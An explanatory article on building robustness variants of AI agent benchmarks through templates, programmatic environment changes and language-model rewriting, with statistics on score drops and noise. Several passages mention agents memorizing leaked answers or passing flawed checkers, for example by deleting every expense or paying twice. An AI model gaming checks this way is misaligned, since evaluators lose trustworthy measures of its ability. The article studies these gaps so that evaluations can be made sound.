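# Generating variants of agent benchmarks with templates, programs and language models

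## Agent tasks, their variants and the three ways of producing them

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for an AI system that acts in software. The system, or agent, is usually a large language model that can call functions, known as tools, to read or change data. It might book a flight, edit a file or move money, and a program then checks whether it succeeded. Most benchmarks have a fixed list of tasks, so their scores don't show how the agent would have done if the user had worded the request differently or the app had held slightly different data. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that benchmarks should generate their tasks from adjustable parameters.

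To measure how fragile an agent's success is, evaluators need many slightly changed copies of each task, called variants. Writing thousands of variants by hand is impractical, but evaluators can fill in a template, change the environment with a program, or have a language model rewrite the task.

### The parts of a task

A task consists of an initial state, an instruction, an environment with tools, and a success checker. The checker is a program that decides from the final state or answer whether the agent succeeded. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) represents a task as a tuple (d, S₀, T, v), where d is a description, S₀ is the initial state, T is a set of tools, and v is a verifier that takes the states before and after the run and returns 1 or 0.

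In an example task set in a payment app, the user has 300 dollars and a contact list with one Alice, Alice Moreno. The instruction is "Send 50 dollars to Alice". The agent has a tool for searching contacts and a tool for sending money. Afterwards, the checker verifies that the database has exactly one new transfer of 50 dollars to Alice Moreno and no other change apart from the two balances.

The checker reads the database because an agent's closing message doesn't prove that the task was done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

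It is easier to forget to check that the agent changed nothing else. The checkers in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) test only that the requested state exists at the end, so an agent that also creates a second record still passes. An audit of the logs found that unrequested writes were rare on those tasks, but in a payment app the same gap would let an agent pay Alice twice and get full marks. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, close this gap by copying the database tables before and after the run and listing every row that the agent added, deleted or modified. The task author specifies which changes to expect and how many of each. Any other change fails the task, unless it is in a field the author has chosen to ignore, such as a timestamp. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a stored correct one across 507 business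 cases, which also catches duplicates.

### Three variants of one payment

A template turns the payment into "Send [amount] dollars to [recipient]", and its checker uses the same two parameters. Filling them with 200 and Bob gives an instance in which the agent must send 200 dollars to Bob and the checker checks for that transfer. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android phone apps, works this way.

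A programmatic environment change uses code to edit the environment and keeps the request the same. A few lines can add a second contact, Alice S., or rename a field of the payment tool from "recipient" to "payee". In language-model rewriting, a model rephrases the instruction, for example as "Could you get fifty bucks over to Alice for me?" It can also rewrite documents, data or tool code.

The request to send Bob 200 dollars is a goal-changing variant because a different outcome counts as success. The checker has to change too, or it would fail every agent that did the task correctly. The reworded request and the renamed field are goal-preserving variants because the same transfer to Alice still counts as success.

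This distinction has a history in software testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits Chen with metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to language-model agents and calls a change meaning-preserving if every correct solution to the original task is also correct for the variant, and vice versa.

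For agents with tools, it matters whether "solution" means the actions or the end state. After the field "recipient" is renamed, a stored sequence of calls that uses the old name produces an error, but the transfer it used to make is still the right one. Gupta defines the relation by the end state and lets the actions differ. That definition is more useful here, because otherwise no change to a tool interface could preserve the goal.

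Goal-preserving variants cannot detect memorized answers. An agent that has memorized "50 to Alice" from a leaked copy of the benchmark will pass every rewording of the task, but it will fail the variant in which it must send 200 dollars to Bob. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* therefore includes one meaning-altering change as a control alongside its seven meaning-preserving ones.

### Robustness variants and harder tasks

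An agent may score lower on a changed task only because the change made the task harder. "Find out from my calendar who came to dinner on Friday and send each of them 50 dollars" is a reasonable task, but an agent that fails it after managing the simple payment has shown a limit of its ability, not fragility. A robustness variant tests the same competence under changed circumstances, so an agent that has the competence should score just as well on it.

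Gupta puts complexity and perturbation on separate scales. Booking a given flight and finding the cheapest flight are two levels of complexity. Synonyms, reordered constraints and irrelevant remarks are levels of perturbation, which can be applied at either level of complexity. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of 800 scenarios in a simulated phone environment, has a noise split that adds random tool errors and events to otherwise unchanged scenarios.

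Pysklo and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of tool calls a perfect agent would need to finish it, which ranges from 1 to 24 across their 224 tasks. Comparing this minimum for a task and its variant is a decent first test of whether the variant is harder. Rewording the payment or renaming a field doesn't change the minimum. If an added record forces the agent to open two contact profiles when one search was enough before, the minimum rises, and part of any drop in score is due to the added difficulty.

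Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and the three difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. This is only weak evidence that robustness and difficulty are distinct, because most of their models barely reacted to the study's tool failures and interface changes, and robustness scores near the maximum vary too little to correlate much with difficulty.

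### When a second Alice changes the task

Adding Alice S. to the contact list leaves the wording of the instruction unchanged but makes it ambiguous, because "Alice" could now refer to either of two contacts.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) treats a name in the request as ambiguous if more than one record remains plausible given everything the instruction and the data reveal. In that case, the agent should ask the user. By this criterion, the second Alice makes the payment variant goal-changing, although the program that produced it changed only the data. The old checker now passes an agent that happens to guess Alice Moreno and fails one that asks which Alice the user means.

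Writing "Alice Moreno" in the instruction fixes the problem. Alice S. is then a distractor, a record that could mislead only a careless agent. The full name also has to go into the original task, or the original and the variant will differ in two respects.

Some cases fall in between, and no formula settles them. For example, the payment history might show no transfers to Alice S. and five earlier transfers of 50 dollars to Alice Moreno. Some users would be glad if the agent acted on this history, and others would be furious. Anthropic's guide describes a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. If the experts would disagree about the payment history, the variant doesn't belong in a robustness test.

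A task with an ambiguous request, such as one that names Alice when there are two, may well belong in a separate test. Acting on the wrong person is a real failure. Suresh Babu and Indukuri built a test set of cases where more than one person or object fits the request, and agents without a safeguard acted on the wrong one in 24 to 26 percent of runs, though they never picked the wrong tool. These are hard cases, so the rate in everyday use may be different. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform underneath *Gaia2*, reports that models tend to carry out the first reading that seems valid. *Gaia2* puts ambiguous requests in a separate split, which tests whether the agent asks for clarification. Pysklo and colleagues have human reviewers add distractor records, and label the resulting tasks by their degree of ambiguity.

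### Matched pairs and score drops

A matched pair is an original task and a variant that differ in only one respect, such as the payment to Alice and its rewording. The payment to Alice and the payment of 200 dollars to Bob are not a matched pair, because both the amount and the recipient changed. If the agent fails to pay Bob, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

For a set of matched pairs, let C be the percentage of originals that the agent solves and P the percentage of variants. The absolute drop is C − P, in percentage points. The relative drop is 100 × (C − P) / C, the percentage of its original score that the agent loses. The larger absolute drop can be the smaller relative drop. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 loses 20 points, or 25 percent of its score, while one that falls from 30 to 20 loses 10 points, or 33 percent. The same happens in *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and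 colleagues, 2026), where the average falls from 70.3 to 55.0 on one benchmark (15.3 points, or 21.8 percent) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on another (6.6 points, or 26.4 percent).

Papers do not always distinguish absolute from relative drops. Gupta reports a fall from 96.88 to 88.12 percent as an "8.8% decline", but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative drop is 9.0 percent. The error matters little when the starting score is close to 100 percent, but from a starting score of 25 percent, a drop of 8.8 points would be a relative drop of 35 percent.

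The relative drop keeps weak agents from looking robust merely because they have little to lose, but it is unstable when scores are low. An agent that solves 3 tasks out of 25 loses a third of its score if it fails one more. Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio P/C and cap it at 1, so an agent that does better on the variants counts as unchanged. If the variants make no difference, chance will still push some ratios above 1 and others below. Because the cap lowers only those above 1, the average will show a small loss that doesn't exist. Reporting C and P themselves lets readers calculate either measure.

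### Running the unchanged task again

An agent can score differently each time it runs on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, without changing anything between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent's scores still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness from the model's choice of words. Small numerical differences remain in the computation, so two runs diverge within the first few percent of their text and can end with quite different solutions.

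Chance differences between runs can make an agent look sensitive to rewording when it isn't. Suppose an agent completes the payment 80 percent of the time, however the user words the request. If each version is run once, the agent will on average pass the original and fail the rewording in 16 cases out of 100 (0.8 × 0.2). An evaluator who collects only those cases would wrongly conclude that the agent is fragile. The reverse happens equally often, so counting both kinds of cases would reveal the mistake. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the edit, which is too strong a claim for a single pair.

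Averaging over tasks reduces the noise, but slowly. With 50 such pairs and one run on each side, chance alone gives the measured drop a standard deviation of about 8 points. Five runs on each side reduce that to about 3.6. A significance test can't replace the missing runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a test on two single runs describes those two runs and cannot establish that the methods behind them differ.

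*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent attempt each unchanged task several times before it attempts any variants. *FIRE* (2026) describes a sound way to analyze the results. This method averages the attempts at each task under each condition, takes the difference between conditions for each task, and then averages those differences. It never treats two attempts at the same task as independent evidence.

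Researchers usually skip repeated runs because of the cost. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated only selected settings because running everything three times would have cost about 7,500 dollars. The measured noise ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 percentage points, so a reported robustness drop of 3 points could be noise.

### Four points of comparison

The three ways of producing variants differ first in whether the success checker remains correct after the task changes. A template supplies a checker with each variant, whereas a model that rewords the payment task may change the amount from fifty to fifteen without anyone noticing. The second difference is whether the evaluator can control perturbation strength, the size of the change, using a measure chosen before any agent runs. The third is diversity, since a hundred more instances of the payment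 template may all test the same thing. The fourth is cost, which includes the cost of generating candidates that fail validation and are discarded.

Few real pipelines use only one of the three methods. Pysklo and colleagues use code to choose the number and kind of tool calls at random, have language models write a matching request, starting data and checker rules, and then send the result to human reviewers. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) labels each of its 22 kinds of perturbation by the method that produces it. Fixed rules produce 11, a language model writes 5, and the test software injects the other 6 as errors while the agent is running. These labels overstate the role of fixed rules, because for some of the 11, code adds a suffix to a tool's name but a language model writes the misleading description.

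## The case for parameterized task templates

A template's author writes the instruction, the checker and the code that prepares the environment, all using the same parameters. For a request to send Bob 200 dollars, the code adds Bob to the contact list and puts enough money in the account. Nobody has to work out the correct result for each new instance, because the code sets it before generating the request.

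Once a template works, generating another instance takes one random draw. Anyone who knows the seed, the number that starts the random generator, can rebuild the instance exactly. If an evaluator suspects that an agent has memorized the published instances, they can use a new seed to generate instances with different answers.

Templates are older than today's agents. MiniWoB++, which builds on work from 2017, has small artificial web pages with tasks such as clicking a particular button, and its code draws new parameters for each run. CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, fills templates with words to produce many test sentences for language software. Newer agent benchmarks apply the same idea to real applications, where preparing and checking the state is much harder.

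### One AndroidWorld task from start to finish

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) presents 116 task templates across 20 Android apps. One template, SendSms, has the instruction "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}".

The code first picks a random phone number and a random message and inserts them into the instruction. It then empties the phone's message database so that no old text can satisfy the checker. The agent gets the instruction and operates the phone by tapping, scrolling and typing. When it stops, the checker searches the message database for a text to the chosen number with the chosen wording. Finally, the code empties the database again so that nothing carries over into the next task.

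The same seed has to reproduce the phone's starting state as well as the wording of the instruction. Rawles and colleagues therefore use an emulated Pixel 6 with fixed versions of Android and the apps, and they set the clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023, at the start of every task. Without the fixed clock, an instruction to delete "this Friday's" events would refer to a different date every week.

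Most of the templates need more preparation than SendSms. For a task that asks the agent to delete a file, the code creates the file along with several others that the agent should leave alone. For a question such as which events the user has on a given date, the code adds events with known titles on that date, plus random events that an exclusion rule keeps off that date so they don't change the correct answer. It then derives the expected answer from the known events by counting them, adding up their values or copying their titles.

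Rawles and colleagues say that writing a checker that stays valid for every set of sampled values takes far more effort than sampling the values. Six volunteers who went through the tasks during development found more than 30 bugs. But some of the work can be reused. For example, the same code checks whether a file exists for the file manager, the note-taking app and the media player. Authors can also join two finished tasks into a longer one, such as writing a note and then texting its contents to someone, and give half the score for each part.

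### What a new seed did to an agent in 2024

Rawles and colleagues ran their own agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, on all 116 tasks with three seeds. It scored 27.6, 26.3 and 33.2 percent. The lowest and highest scores differ by 6.9 points, or about eight tasks.

Three single runs cannot show whether the parameters caused that gap. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied almost as much between runs on unchanged tasks, even though their benchmark was four times as large. To test the parameters' effect, Rawles and colleagues compared repeated runs of five tasks on one fixed seed with runs on varying seeds, using 20 trials per task. The agent failed to add an expense or edit a note on the fixed seed but did both fairly often on varying seeds, and the difference was statistically significant for these two tasks.

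The agent's success on the expense task depended on whether it had to swipe. The app shows its expense categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" and "Social" are visible at once, but "Food" and "Other" appear only after a swipe, and the agent never discovered that it could swipe. An evaluator who ran only one seed would report that the agent can or can't enter expenses depending on which category the seed drew. Either report would be wrong about the agent's general ability, so Rawles and colleagues recommend averaging over several seeds.

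The note-editing result is harder to count as fragility. In that task, the seed decides whether the agent has to add text at the top of a note, add it at the bottom, or replace the whole text. Replacing the text takes more steps, because the agent has to press and hold, select the old text, delete it and then type. A lower success rate on that variant therefore partly reflects its difficulty.

A new seed also redraws every parameter at once, so comparing two seeds doesn't isolate the effect of any one parameter. The researchers had to examine the agent's failures to learn that the expense category caused them. With a template, an evaluator can instead test the effect of the category directly by keeping the expense's name and amount fixed and changing only its category.

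These results describe an agent from 2024, and agents have improved a lot since then. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer agents on AndroidWorld with three seeds each. The best, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, averaged 71.8 percent. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 4.9 points across the agents, and it includes chance differences between runs. So the total score of some current agents barely changes with the seed. The total can stay steady even when some tasks switch from success to failure and others do the reverse. Only repeated runs of single tasks, like those from 2024, would reveal these changes.

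### Changing the data behind a fixed instruction

The parameters of SendSms all appear in the instruction, but a template's parameters don't have to. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 more templates for AndroidWorld's apps, and in many of them the seed changes only what is stored on the phone.

In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to delete all expenses under one dollar. The code fills the expense app with about 20 expenses between 1 and 100 dollars and adds three, four or five smaller ones, depending on the seed. The wording of the request stays the same, but the agent has to find a different set of records each time. The checker counts the remaining expenses under one dollar and passes the agent if there are none, so it doesn't need a list of the records to delete.

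Another template asks which of the user's expenses are above the user's average spending. The correct list depends on the data, so a fixed check wouldn't work. After creating the expenses, the code calculates their average and stores the names of the expenses above it as the expected answer. The checker then requires every stored name to appear in the agent's reply. With another seed, the code repeats the calculation and stores another list.

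The instances of the deletion task are goal-preserving variants of one another because they all have the same success condition. The instances of the averaging task are goal-changing, even though their wording is identical, because the correct answer changes with the expenses. A person editing the expenses by hand could easily miss this and leave the old answer in the checker. A template recalculates the answer automatically.

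Both checkers have a flaw that changing the seed doesn't fix. An agent that deletes every expense would pass the first task, and an agent that lists every expense would pass the second. If a template's check is flawed, every instance of the template has the same flaw.

The same technique would suit the payment app. The instruction could remain "Send 50 dollars to Alice Moreno" while the seed determines the other contacts, the past transfers and the starting balance. The author would have to restrict the possible values, because a balance of 30 dollars makes the payment impossible, and such errors show up only for some seeds. Such a template differs from a program that edits an existing task in that its author planned the change and wrote the checker with it in mind.

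### WorkArena, AppWorld and WebArena

Other benchmarks use templates too, but they differ in how much of the work they leave to people.

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) has the most instances of these benchmarks, with 19,912 across 33 tasks, or about 600 per task. The tasks take place on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for things like support requests and equipment orders. Code fills the instruction templates with values such as menu names and product specifications. For tasks in which the agent submits a form, the checker looks up the new record in the database and compares its fields with the values in the request.

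WorkArena also has a reference solution for every task, a hand-written script that operates the browser and completes the task. If the script succeeds, the instance is solvable. If it stops working after a ServiceNow update, the maintainers know which tasks to repair. Its successor, *WorkArena++* (2024), uses the same mechanisms for 682 tasks that are more complex.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps that an agent operates through function calls, and it has three tasks per template. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a template in which the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The diners and their shares differ across the three tasks, but the checking logic is the same. Abrich found that this logic doesn't detect duplicate requests, so all three tasks have the same flaw, and adding one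 rule fixes them all.

Templates automate much less of the work in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites modeled on real ones. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 812 tasks from 241 templates, or a little over three per template. Human annotators wrote requests such as "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one", replaced the site names with variables, and chose the values themselves. For questions, they also recorded the correct answer to each task individually. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious web tasks, follows the same procedure with 117 templates.

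To add another instance of a WebArena question, a person has to visit the site and find the answer. The template only saves the annotator from writing a new sentence, which is a small part of the work. The argument for templates therefore holds for AndroidWorld and WorkArena, where code can produce the expected result along with the request, but it is much weaker for benchmarks whose templates only fill in blanks in the instructions.

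### Do all instances test the same thing?

A hundred instances of the payment template may all require the same two steps, finding the contact and sending the money. Their results are likely to be correlated, so an evaluator learns less from them than from a hundred unrelated tasks.

Defenders of templates reply that a robustness test should keep the solution plan constant. If an agent pays Alice but fails to pay Bob, and both payments take the same steps, the failure can't be due to a harder plan. Defenders also argue that instances differ more than they seem to. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out that tasks from one WebArena template can require different sequences of actions. In AndroidWorld, some categories require scrolling sideways, a difference that would be hard to guess from the instruction.

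Both replies are correct, but they can't both apply to the same pair of instances. Instances that share a plan add little variety, and when the plan changes, a lower score may be due to added difficulty. An evaluator has to decide whether a template should keep the plan constant or change it, and comparing the minimum number of actions in each instance is a reasonable way to check that it does.

Broadening a narrow benchmark takes more templates, not just more instances, and templates are becoming easier to write. Rawles and colleagues found that once they had programmed the logic for an app, a language model could draft the definitions of new question tasks. The drafts had missing fields, invented fields and vague instructions, so a person had to review each one, but correcting a draft could still be faster than starting from scratch. Gu and colleagues also had a language model write their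 templates, and kept 45 of 56 candidates after three people judged whether a real phone user would ask for each task.

### Stiff wording

Few people would ask a friend to send a text "using Simple SMS Messenger", and the random content can be even stranger. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must add the text "ETBM2jAP6vXqhbpUsfVm" to a note and save it under a new name. An agent that handles such requests may still struggle with the way people talk.

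The instructions are stiff because a checker can only be strict if the request is precise. Drouin and colleagues deliberately make WorkArena's instructions explicit enough to leave no doubt about what the agent should do. *WebChoreArena* reports that vague instructions in WebArena often led agents to give reasonable answers that the checker marked as wrong, and that some tasks failed to specify the answer format. In a robustness test, failures caused by these flaws would look the same as failures caused by a fragile agent.

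Templates can also sound more natural than AndroidWorld's without becoming vague. "Which of my expenses are above my average spending?" is an ordinary question with exactly one correct answer. An author can also write several phrasings for each template and make the phrasing a parameter. But five phrasings by one author will resemble each other, and none will contain the typos, digressions and half-finished thoughts of a real message. The critics are right about this, and a template can only supply a reliable starting point for someone else to reword.

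### Changes that the author didn't foresee

SendSms varies only the number and the message. Its message database is empty at the start of every run, so the task never tests whether the agent can handle a crowded inbox. It also never tests how the agent handles a new app layout or a failed first attempt to send. Changing the seed can't add a difficulty that the template's author didn't think of.

This is a serious limit, since the failures that matter most in practice are often the ones nobody expected. Ordinary variation in the data reduces it a little, because it can lead an agent into parts of an app that the template's author wasn't thinking about. In the expense template, the author varied the category, presumably to have different expenses, and uncovered a problem with scrolling.

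Evaluators need another method to vary anything outside the template. In a separate test, Rawles and colleagues replaced the emulated Pixel 6 with a Pixel 5 that ran an older version of Android. Their agent scored 28.4 percent, within the range of scores from the three seeds. Changing the device apparently affected the score no more than drawing new parameters did, although a single run can't rule out a difference of several points.

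### Converting benchmarks with fixed tasks

Templates are easiest to justify for a benchmark that hasn't been built yet. In a 2024 comparison by Rawles and colleagues, 17 of 24 benchmarks and datasets had exactly one instance of each task. Any checkers in those 17 contain the expected values for that one instance, and Rawles and colleagues warn that changing the parameters is likely to break such checkers.

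Defenders reply that a benchmark needs this conversion only once, and that later authors can build on it. Gu and colleagues wrote their 45 templates for AndroidWorld's existing interface, using its apps, phone setup and checker format. Rawles and colleagues also brought 92 MiniWoB++ tasks into the AndroidWorld framework. But the MiniWoB++ tasks already had parameters, and the 45 new tasks were written as templates, so neither case shows that converting fixed tasks takes little work. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, has 369 tasks with one instance each, and an author converting them would have to read their checkers to find which values they assume. For a benchmark like that, keeping the requested outcome and changing the environment may be more practical.

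## The case for changing the environment by program

A program can add 40 contacts with other names to the payment app, switch the screen to a dark theme, or rename a field of the payment tool. None of these changes affects the requested transfer, so the original checker still works, and nobody has to turn the task into a template first.

Fixed code can also change one thing at a time. If an agent reliably pays Alice on a light screen but keeps failing on a dark one, the theme must be the cause. A failure after a language model has reworded the request is harder to explain, because rewording can change length, tone and detail at once. The code can also make the same change to every task in a benchmark, so evaluators can test whether dark themes hurt an agent in general or only in payment apps.

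### What the code can change

Before a run starts, code can change an app's data, its appearance and the agent's starting screen. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal et al., 2026) presents DigiWorld, a benchmark of phone apps that keep these three separate. Each app has a database for its records, a file that sets which screen is open, and a theme that sets colors, fonts and spacing. Replacing the database can turn a list of 3 contacts into one of 50, and replacing the screen file can start the agent on the settings page instead of the home screen.

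Some of these changes also make a task slightly harder, because finding Alice among 50 contacts may take scrolling and leaving the settings page takes a tap.

For agents that call functions, the code can change the tools with a wrapper, a small program that sits between the agent and the tool. For example, the wrapper can show the agent a payment tool whose "recipient" field is renamed "payee". When the agent makes a payment, the wrapper changes the name back and passes the call on, so the database records the same transfer as it would without the wrapper. The wrapper can also reformat the response, for example by returning the balance as the text "300.00 USD" instead of the number 300. It must not lose information, however. If it drops last names from the contact search results, the agent can no longer tell Alice Moreno from Alice S.

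### Faults during the run

The same kind of wrapper can make a tool fail while the agent is working. Gupta describes one that draws a random number at each tool call to decide whether a fault occurs. Depending on the fault, it either returns an error message without running the tool or runs the tool and alters the response.

If the wrapper returns a timeout error without running the payment tool, the agent should try again. If the tool has already moved the money, trying again would pay Alice twice. Both situations occur in real systems, but they call for different behavior, so the evaluator has to know which one the wrapper creates.

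*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults that are reported to the agent from faults that it has to infer. Timeouts, missing tools and changed tool interfaces all produce an error message, but a corrupted response looks normal and contains wrong data. Tests on every task confirm that corruption changes only the returned value and not the environment's state, so the checker still has correct data.

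A fault can only affect an agent that calls the faulty tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, timeouts and corrupted responses occurred in 99 and 97 percent of the runs meant to have them. Missing tools and changed interfaces occurred in only 71 and 74 percent, even though the code chose which tools to alter from the task's known solution. If a fault lowers success by 20 points whenever it occurs, but occurs in 71 percent of runs, the average drop is about 14 points. Excluding the runs where the fault didn't occur doesn't fully solve this, because whether it occurred depended on the agent's choices.

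Task length causes a similar problem. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the fault probability to each eligible step. At 10 percent per step, a task with two eligible steps has a 19 percent chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has a 65 percent chance. Long tasks will therefore seem more fragile even if the agent handles each fault equally well.

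The best argument for injecting faults by program is that developers can repeat a failure exactly. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records all tool responses from a normal run, then runs the agent again with one of 12 types of fault. It reuses the recorded responses while the agent makes the same calls and contacts the real tools once the agent's calls differ. A developer can then test a fix against the identical fault. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised success on timeout errors from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent. No fix helped with outdated data, where success stayed at three or four cases out of ten. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong response.

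Silent failures are hard to interpret, though. Suppose the wrapper reports a false balance. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, later tool calls may reveal the true value in time, too late, or not at all. An agent that couldn't have noticed the error hasn't shown the same weakness as one that ignored the correct balance.

Some faults also make tasks impossible. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), injected faults cut average scores from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. But many of the faults were permanent. No agent can pay Alice if the only payment tool never works again, so a drop under permanent faults reflects both fragile agents and impossible tasks. A reference solution that retries and uses alternative tools would show which tasks remain possible.

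### Eight versions of six simple apps

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small apps so that they could freely change the apps' content and appearance. The apps are a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop, all written in Python. Plain text files hold their data, colors, fonts and labels, and editing a line in one of them produces a new version. An instance runs on a single processor with less than 10 megabytes of memory, whereas a full clone of a website, like those in WebArena, can need over 100 gigabytes.

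The checker compares the complete state of the apps with a target state, so it also catches unrequested changes. A check this strict is easy to build because the researchers control all of the data.

Ullrich and colleagues tested seven agents on 15 simple tasks in eight versions of the apps. One version was unchanged. Each of the others applied one change to all six apps: a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is already complete. The following table gives the success rates for five of the models, averaged over all 15 tasks.

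| Model | Unchanged | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (unchanged) | 84% (hard-to-read font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (hard-to-read font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading text) |

Ullrich and colleagues emphasize that Kimi-VL's success rate ranges from 63 to 4 percent, but this excludes tasks it never solved in any version. Over all tasks, the range is 29 to 2 percent, which is still large. UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, completes almost no tasks in the dark theme. The changes barely affect the two strongest models, and GPT-4o does slightly better in every changed version than in the original. So the apps show that some small models are severely fragile, but they don't show that capable agents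 are fragile in general.

Ullrich and colleagues also measured the standard deviation of an agent's results on a task, both over repeated runs in one version and over the runs in all versions. For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the deviation across all versions was more than twice as large. The researchers conclude that testing in a single version overestimates reliability.

Part of that gap may come from the number of runs. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time in every version, three runs will often all succeed and give a deviation of zero, so the average deviation over three runs is about 0.16. Over the 24 runs from all eight versions, it is about 0.28, even though the version makes no difference. Some tasks had more than three runs per version, which reduces this bias. The drop in UI-TARS's performance with the dark theme is better evidence, because it appears in the success rates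 themselves. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in 93 percent of runs in the unchanged version and in none with the dark theme.

### DigiWorld and its three checks

DigiWorld is far larger, with 15 hand-built Android apps, including apps for payments, banking, email, shopping, travel and smart homes. Of its 387 scenarios, 304 each take place in a single app and 83 combine several steps into longer tasks. The scenarios are templates such as "Send [amount] to [recipient]", and filling them in gives over 4,300 instances.

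Each app also has about ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting screens. A configuration combines one instance with one of each, which gives roughly 4.3 million combinations. D'Oro and colleagues report verifying over 3.2 million of them. No person could review that many, so code checks them before any agent runs.

Some scenarios for the request to send Alice 50 dollars need extra records, such as an earlier payment. Each data profile has different users and contacts, so the coherence check fills the blanks in those records from the profile's own database. The payment then refers to people who exist there. The check can also fill in an amount safely below the user's balance.

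The feasibility check tests whether a profile meets the conditions for the task. For a transfer, the wallet must contain at least the amount sent, so a profile with 30 dollars works for a transfer of 20 but not for one of 50. Other rules set a minimum or maximum number of records. If an added record refers to an item in the database, the code automatically creates a rule that the item must exist.

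The triviality check runs the success checker before the agent acts. If the profile already contains the required result, an agent could pass by doing nothing, so the code removes that configuration.

These checks cover only the conditions someone has written down, so they don't guarantee that a request is unambiguous. A profile with two contacts named Alice could be coherent, feasible and nontrivial. A rule allowing at most one Alice would catch the problem, and DigiWorld can express such a rule, but D'Oro and colleagues mention maximums only for lists with limited room, such as saved addresses.

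### Replaying recorded actions

D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated why a fixed environment is a problem. They recorded a leading model's actions when it solved a task, then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the same taps, clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen.

| Benchmark | Original model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
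| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can score higher than the model because one successful attempt is enough to copy. If a model solves a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83 percent. When the task always starts in the same state and the app always reacts in the same way, the recorded actions will work every time, so the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k.

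On DigiWorld, the data, theme and starting screen change, so the script's recorded taps land on the wrong things. Its remaining successes came from simple navigation, such as opening the contact list, where the button stays in the same place. It failed almost completely on tasks that depend on the data, such as searching or filtering.

This is strong evidence that blind repetition fails when a program changes the environment. D'Oro and colleagues don't claim that current agents get their OSWorld scores by blind repetition, and this isn't evidence that they do. Changes that preserve the goal, such as a new theme or starting screen, also can't reveal that an agent has memorized the answer to a question.

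### Differences that chance can explain

D'Oro and colleagues used DigiWorld to measure how much each factor matters. They compared matched pairs of configurations, such as the same payment, data and starting screen in two themes, and averaged the absolute difference in success rate across pairs. For Claude, the average was 0.19 for the task's parameters, 0.17 for the data, 0.16 for the theme and 0.14 for the starting screen. Across the three leading models they tested, the averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.21.

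The shift of 0.16 from a change of theme may be partly due to chance, because chance differences can't cancel out when their signs are ignored. If both configurations have the same true success rate p and n runs each, the expected absolute difference is about 2√(p(1 − p)/(πn)) for larger n. With p = 0.5 and 20 runs, that is about 0.13. The table shows the expected average difference if the theme had no effect, with exact values for one and three runs.

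| Runs per configuration | True success rate 0.5 | True success rate 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

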